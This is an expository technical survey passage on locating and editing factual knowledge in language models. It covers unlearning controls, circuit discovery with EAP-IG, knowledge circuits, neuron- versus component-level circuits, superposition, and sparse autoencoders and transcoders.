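Training the MLP layers can change a behaviour, which is unsurprising because they make up most of the model. To learn anything about where the behaviour is located, the experimenter has to compare them with other parts of the model. One comparison is to train random subsets of the weights, matched to the MLP layers in size, data and care of tuning, which shows what any subset that large could do. Another is to train only the attention weights, which tests whether the MLP layers are needed at all. If these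 alternatives work just as well, the success of training the MLP layers is not evidence of where the behaviour was.

A model trained to forget a fact can learn to withhold the answer in the format used for training while still giving it in another, so testing only that format doesn't show that the fact is gone. In a relearning test, which is a stricter check, the experimenter retrains the model on the true answers to half of the forgotten facts and tests it on the other half. If the facts are independent, the retraining data contain nothing about the second half, so above-chance accuracy there suggests that the information was still in the weights. The experimenter also needs to check for side effects, because damage to the whole model would lower the score on the forgotten facts too.

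### Choosing layers by mechanism

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, ran several of these controls on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They compared two ways of choosing which parts of the model to train. The first, output tracing, ranks parts by their effect on the final answer, using causal tracing or attribution patching (a faster approximation to activation patching). The second looks for the MLP layers that first add the fact to the subject's representation, a stage they call fact lookup.

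For facts about athletes, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. The probes became much more accurate between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8, depending on the model, so they took the MLP layers in that range as the lookup stage. For CounterFact, they worked backwards from the output, first finding the attention heads and MLP layers that act on it directly, and then the earlier MLP layers with the largest effect through those components.

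The lookup, output-tracing and random subsets had the same number of parameters. Guo and colleagues also trained all the MLP layers and, separately, the whole model. In one experiment, they trained the models to forget that basketball players play basketball but still recall which sports other athletes play.

| Part trained | Basketball facts still recalled | Other facts recalled | Basketball facts in multiple-choice format | General knowledge exam |
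|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0% | 100% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The model produced using attribution patching still chose basketball in more than three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions, although the first column alone would suggest perfect localisation. Training the lookup layers lowered this share to 11%, with no visible loss of general knowledge.

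The comparison with less targeted training is closer. There were four sports to choose from, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Training all the MLP layers brought the score close to that level, and training the whole model took it somewhat lower, so training the MLP layers as a block had no advantage on this test. The 11% for fact lookup may partly reflect a learned tendency to avoid answering "basketball" rather than more complete forgetting.

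The clearest benefit came from a different task, in which the edit had to change the sport of 16 or 64 individual athletes to a random wrong one. In the format used for training, all the methods did about equally well, including random subsets of the same size, so success in that format is not evidence about location. Only the lookup edits carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice format, where they produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the other methods. The lookup edits were also the most robust in multiple-choice format on CounterFact.

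Edits at the fact-lookup layers were harder to undo by retraining than edits guided by output tracing. After retraining on half of the edited athletes, models edited by output tracing recovered up to 63% of the original answers for the other half, while models edited at the lookup layers recovered about 20%. However, Guo and colleagues describe training the whole model, all MLP layers, random components or random MLP layers as competitive with fact lookup on this test. On CounterFact, no edited model recovered more than 7% of the original answers, so the test could not distinguish between the methods.

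Probes gave more direct evidence of overriding. In models edited by output tracing, probes could still recover an athlete's original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, even though the model now named a different one. The lookup edits left the least trace of the original sport. This is partly expected, because Guo and colleagues chose the lookup layers by where probes start to succeed and then trained those layers. The multiple-choice results don't have this circularity.

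They explain the difference by saying that output tracing tends to select the parts that turn a fact into an answer, so training changes those parts and leaves the fact in place. In Gemma-7B, causal tracing and attribution patching did select later MLP layers over the lookup layers, though in Gemma-2-9B causal tracing included some early MLP layers. To check which parts editing relies on, they also looked for about 6 million weights whose removal would produce the edit. For causal tracing, these made up 0.15% of the weights in the MLP layers that extract answers and 0.13% of those in the lookup layers. This difference is very small, so it is weak evidence for the explanation.

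The controls also have weaknesses. Guo and colleagues tuned learning rates separately for fact lookup, causal tracing and the whole model, then reused those rates for the remaining methods, so the random subsets may have done worse than they would have with their own tuned rates. None of the baselines trained attention alone. The researchers saw that some attention heads after layer 2 affected how the model represents an athlete's sport, but left them out because earlier work had assigned this stage to MLP layers. Training another block of consecutive MLP layers, just above the lookup range, would help show whether the mechanism matters or whether early layers are simply better to train.

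Still, this is good evidence that localisation can help, and it doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether a trace predicts how easily one can overwrite a fact at a layer. Guo and colleagues found that layers about equally easy to train can differ greatly in how well the change carries over to another format.

Later tests have been less encouraging. Wang and Veitch (2025) optimised interventions on the activations of attention heads and found that randomly chosen heads worked about as well as those selected by localisation. Lee and colleagues (2025) planted facts in known weights and found that confining unlearning to those weights did not reliably improve the balance between forgetting and retention. There doesn't yet seem to be a study that compares where probes can read a set of facts, where the model uses them, and where training changes them most reliably, all in the same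 model.

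## Circuits of attention heads and whole MLP layers

A circuit should include the attention heads that supply input to a block of MLP layers and the later parts of the model that use its output. Restoring or editing the block does not reveal these connections. Many published circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP layers, so they describe how those layers work with the rest of the model but not what happens inside them.

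### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers first represent the model as a graph whose nodes are the token embedding, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output. Every component reads the residual stream, so it has an edge from nearly every earlier component. Researchers can ablate a single edge by changing one component's contribution to another's input while all other components still receive the original contribution.

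Even a small model has many edges. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer, and Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, counts 32,491 edges in it. The 144 heads receive 31,320 of these, the 12 MLP layers receive 1,014, and the output receives 157. The heads receive the most because each one takes three separate inputs from the stream. Two determine which positions it attends to, and the third determines what it copies.

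Activation patching would need a separate run of the model for every edge. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. Let $a_c(x)$ be the activation of component $c$ on the clean prompt $x$, let $x'$ be the corrupted prompt, and let $L$ be the score of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer. If the score changed in a straight line, patching the corrupted activation into the clean run would change it by

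$$\big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c},$$

and a single backward pass through the model gives this derivative for every component.

As with knowledge neurons, this derivative can be close to zero even for an important component. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a method from Hanna and colleagues (2024), therefore averages it over inputs between the two prompts. If $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score that Li and Subramani compute for a component is

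$$\big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_c},$$

with $m = 5$ steps. To score an edge, one takes the derivative with respect to the input of the receiving component instead.

Suppose $L$ equals a component's activation up to 2 and stays at 2 beyond that. The activation is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so patching lowers $L$ by 2. The derivative at the clean prompt is zero, so plain attribution patching gives the component a score of zero. If the activation rises in proportion to the embeddings, the five steps of EAP-IG evaluate the derivative at activations of 0, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2. The derivative is 1 at the first three points and 0 at the last two, for an average of 0.6 and a score of −2.4, which is much closer to the true effect of −2.

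However, changing the embeddings changes every activation in the model at once, so the score can differ from the effect of patching one component alone.

The remaining step is pruning. According to *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), researchers usually average each edge's scores over a dataset and keep the fewest top-ranked edges that reach a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%, on held-out examples. During this check, the edges outside the circuit typically carry activations from corrupted prompts. The resulting circuit may not be minimal, because some top-ranked edges may be unnecessary once the others are included.

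A circuit explains a behaviour when researchers can say what its parts do. The standard example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand in GPT-2 small. It completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the name that appears only once. The circuit has 26 attention heads in several groups. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John" at the end of the sentence, and a final group copies "Mary" to the output. Further patching experiments can test each group's role. The circuit contains no MLP layers, and the task requires no knowledge about the world because the answer is in the prompt.

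### Knowledge circuits

Factual recall differs in that the answer has to come from the weights. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for circuits for 14 kinds of knowledge, including the official languages of countries and the colours of fruit, mainly in GPT-2 medium. They did not use EAP-IG. They went through the edges one at a time, set each edge to zero and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer $o$ fell:

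$$S(e) = \log P(o) - \log P_{\text{without } e}(o).$$

If the loss was below a threshold, set between 0.005 and 0.02, they deleted the edge and continued with the smaller graph. This took one or two days for each kind of knowledge.

The resulting circuits have 92 to 573 edges, with an average of 334. GPT-2 medium, with 24 layers of 16 heads, has about 232,000 edges if one counts them as for GPT-2 small, so even the largest circuit has about 0.25% of them. To test whether the circuits were sufficient, Yao and colleagues ran each one alone and counted how often the right answer was among the ten highest-ranked words.

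| Kind of knowledge | Edges | Circuit, facts used to build it | Full model, test facts | Circuit, test facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Country of a landmark | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Language of a country | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Native language of a person | 92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 433 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
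| Average of all 14 kinds | 334 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The circuits were built almost entirely from facts that the full model got right, and its average score on those facts was 0.98. The circuits therefore kept about three-quarters of the model's performance on those facts. Random connected circuits of the same size scored zero on every test set. This baseline is easy to beat, since a model that has lost over 99% of its edges at random could hardly produce anything.

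The averages on the test facts, 0.44 and 0.47, suggest no overall loss from using the circuits, but some circuits did much better or worse than the full model. The fruit circuit lost most of the model's ability, while the circuit for official languages far outperformed the full model. Yao and colleagues suggest that this circuit removes noise added by other components. Another possibility is that it mainly raises the names of common languages, whichever country the prompt mentions. That would often put the right language in the top ten even if the circuit didn't recall the particular fact. A stricter score that counts only the top-ranked word would help distinguish these explanations.

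We can learn more about the role of MLP layers from the circuits than from the scores. One circuit completes "The official language of France is" with "French". At the last position, "French" first becomes the highest-ranked word after MLP layer 17 (counting from zero). Of the three attention heads that feed this layer, one, the relation head, attends to the words that express the relation and outputs words like "language". Another, which Yao and colleagues call a mover head, attends to "France" and carries information to the last position. Removing the mover head makes "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" more likely, whereas removing the relation head makes uninformative words like "a" and "that" more likely. So the relation head seems to make the answer a language, and the mover head seems to make it the right language.

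An account of MLP layers alone would miss both of these contributions. It might also misplace the decisive step, because layer 17 acts here at the last position of the prompt, whereas causal tracing had highlighted MLP layers at the subject. The mover head's output already contains "French" and contributes directly to the final answer. Yao and colleagues therefore doubt an earlier proposal that such heads carry only the country's name, which a later MLP layer converts into the language.

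But the circuit treats the MLP layer, with its 4,096 neurons, as a single unit. It shows only which components feed the layer and what the residual stream contains afterwards. The layer would have the same place in the graph whether it retrieves "French" from its own weights when it receives "France" and "language", or amplifies the "French" that the mover head has already supplied.

Knowledge circuits can also show how an edit works. Yao and colleagues used ROME to make a model name Intel in answer to a question about a controller. Before the edit, a mover head in layer 15 attended to "controller" and output that word. Afterwards it output "Intel", which it could now read from the subject's position. This fits the idea that an edit can intercept a fact before it reaches the answer. Fine-tuning the first MLP layer produced the same answer by adding "Intel" strongly to the residual stream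 from the start. After either edit, the model also gave "Intel" as the creator of Windows Server. These are single cases, but they show that two edits with the same result on the target prompt can affect a circuit differently.

### The size of a circuit depends on the target

The size of a circuit, even one with only 92 edges, depends partly on how much of the behaviour it has to preserve. Elimadi measured this dependence in two versions of GPT-2 small, after training both further from the same checkpoint on the same billion tokens. One version had ordinary training. The other had adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by training it with small changes to the token embeddings, chosen to increase its error. Both versions still picked the right name in over 99% of the indirect-object sentences.

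He then ranked the edges with EAP-IG and recorded the smallest circuit, among a fixed series of sizes, that reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness target | Edges, ordinary training | Edges, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model's circuit contains 3% of the graph at a target of 85% and about half at 95%. The target also determines which of the two models seems simpler. At 70%, the ordinary model has the smaller circuit, but at 90% its circuit is four times as large as the other model's. Elimadi considers anything below 85% too incomplete to count as a circuit, while Rai and colleagues give 80% as the usual minimum. Nothing about the model itself determines which minimum is correct.

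The counts are coarse, because the true threshold could lie anywhere between the last circuit size that failed and the first that passed. A tie in the table could therefore hide a difference between the two models, but this can't explain the gap at 95%. The advantage of adversarial training at high targets also recurred in every qualifying model of a series and with a second set of training texts. The study covers one main task in one small model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to others. But any claim that a behaviour depends on a certain number of components needs to come with the faithfulness those components achieve.

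### One task, several circuits

The standard procedure averages scores over a dataset and returns one circuit, so it assumes that the model handles every example the same way. Rai and colleagues tested this assumption by mixing two tasks.

The two tasks were addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads a text like "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what one of the boxes contains. The researchers used EAP-IG to find three circuits in Llama-3.1-8B, one for each task and one for an equal mixture of the two. Each circuit had 5% of the model's edges.

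| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task hardly works on the other task's examples, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for the two. Yet the mixture of both tasks produced one circuit that is at least as faithful on each task as that task's own circuit. Of its edges, 28% belong to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit and 2% to neither. The circuit seems to combine two mechanisms rather than contain one that serves both tasks, and this cannot be seen from its high faithfulness.

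The same figures show that faithfulness only loosely constrains which edges a circuit contains. The mixed circuit and the addition circuit are the same size and equally faithful on addition, but they share only 43% of their edges. More than half of the addition circuit's edges can therefore be replaced without loss on that task. Someone who found only one of these circuits might have wrongly concluded that addition needs every edge in it.

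Mixing can also happen unintentionally, when a single task includes examples that a model handles in different ways. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. They counted a failure when a circuit was less faithful on another variant than that variant's own circuit was, by more than sampling noise could explain.

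| Task | Pairs where both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transfer in both directions. Some failures are large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first item in a list has a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 when the question is about the eighth item. Other failures may be slight, since any shortfall beyond noise counts. If a pair transfers in only one direction, one variant could need everything the other needs and something more, so the seven pairs that fail in both directions are the strongest evidence of separate mechanisms. Entity binding supplies three-quarters of all pairs, and circuits for sequence completion always transferred,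 so the overall proportion is a poor guide to tasks in general.

The four tasks don't include factual recall, but the earlier evidence suggests it would have similar problems. *Summing Up the Facts* found several mechanisms that contribute to one answer, and Chen and colleagues found that the neurons for a fact often change with the wording of the question. As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by their attribution scores and finding a separate circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where the mechanisms differ, to test by measuring how faithful each circuit is on the other groups.

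### Consistent components and specific neurons

Li and Subramani ran the most systematic test of how useful component circuits are. They studied Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3-4B on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects described in a text, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

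For each task, they scored every unit on each of 1,000 examples and kept the top-scoring 10% for each example as a set. The units in at least half of these sets form the task's circuit. They then set the circuit to zero and measured the model's accuracy on 200 other examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the units, and again with single neurons. They also repeated it with RelP, a second attribution method that uses a modified form of the gradient.

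| Average over models and tasks | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse across examples (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap with mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

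With EAP-IG, nearly nine-tenths of the components that matter for one example recur in at least half of the others. But ablating a task's own circuit lowers its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. By contrast, less than a twentieth of the neurons selected for one example belong to the task's neuron circuit, yet ablating that circuit harms the task far more than ablating another task's circuit does. This difference between components and neurons remains with mean ablation, so it is not just a side effect of setting activations to zero.

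Neuron circuits are only relatively specific to their tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neurons removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55 to 72% of its accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks. Ablating another task's neurons still removed 26 to 31% of its accuracy on these tasks.

Li and Subramani also tried sparse features in Gemma 2 2B, taken from the residual stream rather than the MLP layers. Feature circuits resembled neuron circuits on most measures. Their specificity gap was 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy, against 29.7% for neuron circuits, although they had only about a tenth as many units. Mean reuse was higher for features (17.3%) than for neurons (9.4%), mostly because of addition, but both were far below the 91 to 100% for components in the same model.

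### Why component circuits look alike

Much of the consistency comes from MLP layers. The table below gives the average number of MLP layers among the top 10% of components, as ranked by EAP-IG.

| Model | MLP layers in the model | Components selected per example | MLP layers among them, addition | MLP layers among them, indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 24 | 23.7 | 22.2 |
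| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 70 | 28.0 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 119 | 35.1 | 30.3 |

In Gemma 2 2B the method selects 24 components, and on addition nearly all of them are MLP layers. The model has only 26 MLP layers, so any two sets of 24 share at least 22. Once MLP layers outrank attention heads, the circuits must be nearly the same for every example and every task, even if the tasks use these layers in completely different ways. MLP layers may rank higher partly because the ranking compares unequal units. Each MLP layer's score adds up the effects of 9,216 neurons, and the layer is ranked against single attention heads.

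This also affects the other measures. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 MLP layers, so none remain for the matched random set used to measure necessity. In such a case, a high necessity score may show only that the model needs its MLP layers more than it needs an equal number of heads. Specificity has a similar problem. If removing most of the MLP layers leaves a model unable to do any task, accuracy drops as far as it can whichever circuit the experimenter removes, so the gap is necessarily zero.

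The gap could therefore be larger for smaller circuits, as it is on addition. With only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit is specific in most of the models. At 5% and above, component circuits generally show little specificity, with exceptions in the Gemma models. When Li and Subramani removed only the addition circuit's components that were not in another task's circuit, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by an average of 25% on other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the unshared components harmed the remaining tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Addition is thus the only one of the six tasks for which they found clearly specific components.

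A circuit's composition also depends on its size. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP layers make up 82% of the addition circuit when it is built from the top 5% of components, but 14% when it is built from the top 30%. At a 10% cut-off, the smaller sets for each example already include all 28 MLP layers, so raising the cut-off further can only add heads. A finding that a task's circuit consists mostly of MLP layers may therefore reflect little more than the researcher's choice of cut-off.

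The share of MLP layers in a circuit also depends on the attribution method. For the indirect-object task in Gemma 2 2B, MLP layers make up 95% of the EAP-IG circuit and 19% of the RelP circuit. Across all tasks and models, Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units in both divided by the number in either. Circuits that different methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 at the component level, compared with 0.56 for circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks. The choice of method therefore affects the result more than the choice of task does. Component circuits from RelP also scored much lower on necessity than those from EAP-IG, at 0.11 against 0.56.

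### What recurrence can miss

In the indirect-object task, how often a component recurred across examples was a poor guide to its importance. Ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, and experiments with sparse features in Gemma 2 2B suggest why. Zeroing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples also had no effect, and the model still got every answer right. But when the researchers ablated the top 10% of features for each example separately, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats, making the name at least a hundred thousand times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, whereas the features that select the name differ from one example to the next.

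Factual recall could well have the same structure. If the units that supply "Rome" differ from those that supply "Paris", a circuit of units that recur across many facts would omit both and keep only the units that such questions share. Boolean logic failed differently, with component circuits that were highly consistent but barely necessary. The models were not very good at this task even before ablation (Gemma 2 2B was close to guessing), so ablation had little accuracy to remove.

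The two ARC tasks come closest to testing factual knowledge, but none of the six tasks directly measures whether MLP layers are specific to factual recall. To make the corrupted ARC prompts, Li and Subramani reordered the answer choices so that the right answer had a different letter, but they kept the same question, which depends on the same fact. Components that retrieve the fact may therefore behave alike on both prompts and receive low scores, while those that match the answer to its letter receive high ones.

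In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used another method to trace which components of OLMo-7B contribute to sentences about 160 facts, at 40 points during training and in the final model. The number of active attention heads rose from 113 early in training to 423 out of 1,024. Of these, 233 had a general role, contributing to more than a tenth of all the words in the sentences on average, and 99 contributed only to the answers for particular facts. So more than half of the active heads were not specific to producing the answer, even though the task was factual recall. Hakimi and colleagues also report that the roles of MLP layers changed less during training than those of attention heads.

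### Shared machinery or a coarse unit

The lack of specificity may come from the model rather than from a failure of the method. Li and Subramani point out that a model may use the same parts for many tasks. MLP layers could convert words into a useful form or supply general knowledge that any task might need, and reusing these operations might help a model generalise. If so, the shared part of the circuits is a real mechanism and worth studying.

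They examined the shared part in Llama-3.2-3B, where 17 components belong to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP layers, half of those in the model, and three are attention heads. One head mostly attends to the marker at the beginning of the text, which is common for heads that contribute little on a given prompt. Another attends to the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in the indirect-object task. The third attends to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. The last two heads fit the idea of general-purpose machinery, but Li and Subramani did not analyse the 14 MLP layers, which contain almost 115,000 neurons.

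Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 medium's indirect-object circuit also belong to its circuit for a task about coloured objects, and took this as a sign that the two tasks share an algorithm. A shared algorithm is plausible for these tasks, since both involve finding a word in the prompt and copying it, but much less plausible for addition and school science, whose component circuits also overlap substantially.

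Tasks that share an MLP layer seem to rely on largely different neurons within it. The overlap between neuron circuits was at most 0.19 for any pair of tasks except the two parts of ARC, which had between 0.35 and 0.56. This comparison includes only neurons that recur in at least half of a task's examples, so the tasks could still share others. But it suggests that much of the overlap between component circuits comes from counting a whole MLP layer as one unit.

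## Circuits of neurons and sparse features

To explain how a model recalls a fact, we need to know what happens inside its MLP layers, and circuits of whole components don't show this. Researchers have tried to explain these layers using single neurons and learned sparse features, and they disagree about which unit is better. An early and unusually thorough attempt with neurons mostly failed, which helps explain the interest in sparse features.

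### Looking up an athlete's sport

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) studied how Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model, completes prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The Google DeepMind team chose this narrow task because they needed to understand the whole circuit before they could look inside its MLP layers. Early attention heads bring the athlete's first name to the position of the surname. Early MLP layers combine the two names and add information about the sport to the residual stream, where later attention heads read it.

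The team then isolated the lookup by feeding MLP layers 2 to 6 (counting from zero) the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, and reading off one number for each of three sports. With unchanged weights from Pythia, these five layers produced the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. This localises the lookup well to a group of layers, but those layers contain 51,200 neurons, and the researchers wanted to know what the neurons do.

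The lookup can't simply add up evidence from the two names. Suppose a neuron adds a number for the first name to a number for the surname, and activates when the total exceeds a threshold $t$. If it activates for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who played basketball, then

$$(n_{\text{Michael}} + n_{\text{Jordan}}) + (n_{\text{Tim}} + n_{\text{Duncan}}) > 2t .$$

The totals for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" use the same four numbers, so at least one of those totals must also exceed $t$. A neuron that responds to both real players therefore also responds to at least one of these mixed names, which may not belong to a real person.

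A neuron can avoid this by responding only to a particular combination. If $m$ is 1 for the first name Michael and $j$ is 1 for the surname Jordan, and both are otherwise 0, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(m + j - 1)$ is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else. The Google DeepMind researchers tested a less wasteful version of this idea, in which each neuron recognises several full names and outputs every fact the model knows about those people. It made three predictions, and all of them failed:

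- The five layers should work in parallel, since each neuron reads the names directly. But blocking the paths between layers made the predictions worse, especially for paths that start at layer 2.
- A neuron that recognises Michael Jordan should matter for everything the model knows about him. The researchers ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about him. The effects on different facts were nearly uncorrelated, except for two facts whose answers were both years.
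- The neurons that pass the sport on to later heads should be the ones that combine the names. In the median case, a neuron's own activation function accounted for only about 23% of the combining, and earlier layers had already done the rest.

To measure how far a neuron combines the names, they compared its average activation $E$ on four kinds of name:

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{Michael, other surname}) - E(\text{other first name, Jordan}) + E(\text{neither}).$$

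This is zero for a neuron that adds up the two names and positive for one that needs both.

They also considered a two-stage process, in which the first layers would turn each pair of names into a vector almost unrelated to any other pair's, and the later layers would look up the sport for that vector. If the first layers did nothing else, a probe could not read the sport from them. However, probes improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. A weaker version, in which the stages overlap, fits most of the evidence, but the researchers found it very hard to think of a result that would rule it out.

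One neuron did have a recognisable role. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 was more active for a baseball player than for another athlete about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the mean raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which lowers the typical probability of the right answer from about 85% to 75%. The neuron therefore contributes to the answer but isn't necessary for it. It partly amplifies what earlier layers have computed, and it also activates on unrelated text, such as the heading "External Links" in Wikipedia articles.

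Nanda and colleagues say they fell short of their main goal. Their best guess is that several layers implement the lookup together and that it has little further structure to interpret. Knowing that one Michael plays basketball doesn't help you predict another Michael's sport, so a model that memorises such facts may not need any meaningful intermediate steps. Two years later, *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) still described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear.

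### Why a fact might have no neurons of its own

Nanda and colleagues chose facts partly because they expected to find superposition there. In a small example of superposition, three features share two dimensions as unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the dot products of the stream with the three vectors are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU removes the negative values and leaves the right answer. If the first two features are active together, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so both features appear at half their strength. If all three are active, the vectors cancel and every dot product is 0.

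Two dimensions can hold three features if the features are rarely active together. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions, so each feature can have its own direction and interfere only slightly with the others.

Facts about people suit this arrangement well. A surname at a given position usually refers to one person, so the model never has to look up Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth there at once. There are also always more facts to learn, so further compression remains useful. Nanda and colleagues guess that models like GPT-3 and GPT-4 store more facts than they have neurons.

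If so, each fact depends on many neurons, which it shares with many other facts. Ablating one neuron would have little effect on any particular fact. This would explain why the athlete study found no small set of neurons, but another possible explanation is that the model spreads a fact over many neurons that duplicate each other.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features don't line up with neurons, a sparse autoencoder may still find them. It calculates the coefficients $f(x)$ and the reconstruction $\hat x$ of an activation vector $x$ as

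$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b .$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features' directions. A common way to train the matrices is to minimise

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

where the second term penalises active features. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

This describes what an MLP layer's output contains but not how the layer computed it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that such a feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing it back through the layer can therefore produce a circuit too large to study.

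A transcoder instead learns the layer's computation, with $x$ now standing for the layer's input:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + c), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b .$$

This has the same form as a plain MLP layer, but with many more hidden units, only a few of which are active at once. This form makes connections between layers easy to calculate. If feature $i$ in an earlier layer has the output vector $v_i$ and feature $j$ in a later layer has the input vector $e_j$, then, ignoring normalisation, $i$ contributes $f_i\,(v_i \cdot e_j)$ to the input of $j$ at the same position. The dot product is fixed, so only $f_i$ changes from prompt to prompt.

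Ameisen and colleagues (2025) introduced cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later MLP outputs as well as that of their own layer. The predicted output of MLP layer $l$ is

$$\hat m^{(l)} = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,l' \to l}\, f^{(l')} + b^{(l)} .$$

With ordinary transcoders, a concept that several layers amplify would appear as a separate feature in each layer. A cross-layer transcoder can represent it with one feature, which makes the circuit shorter.

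### From features to a circuit

Marks and colleagues build sparse feature circuits from ordinary autoencoders, trained on the outputs of attention and MLP layers and on the residual stream. They take pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent", where the first needs a plural verb and the second a singular one. For each feature, they use integrated gradients to estimate how much the preference for the right verb would change if the feature took its value from the other prompt. They keep the features whose estimated effects pass a threshold, then score the connections between them in a similar way. Whatever an autoencoder fails to reconstruct becomes an error node, which can also be part of the circuit.

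An attribution graph, the method of Ameisen and colleagues, describes a single prompt. They replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder and add back its errors as constants, so that the result gives exactly the original output on that prompt. They also freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalisation layers. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own activation functions, so the input to a feature $t$ is a plain sum,

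$$h_t = \sum_s f_s\, w_{s \to t} + b_t ,$$

over earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. Each term is the weight of one edge in the graph. They then prune the graph to the nodes and edges that contribute most to the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which make the model more likely to name a capital. Together, the Texas and "say a capital" features raise the score of "Austin", partly through further features that specifically promote that word. A weaker connection leads directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

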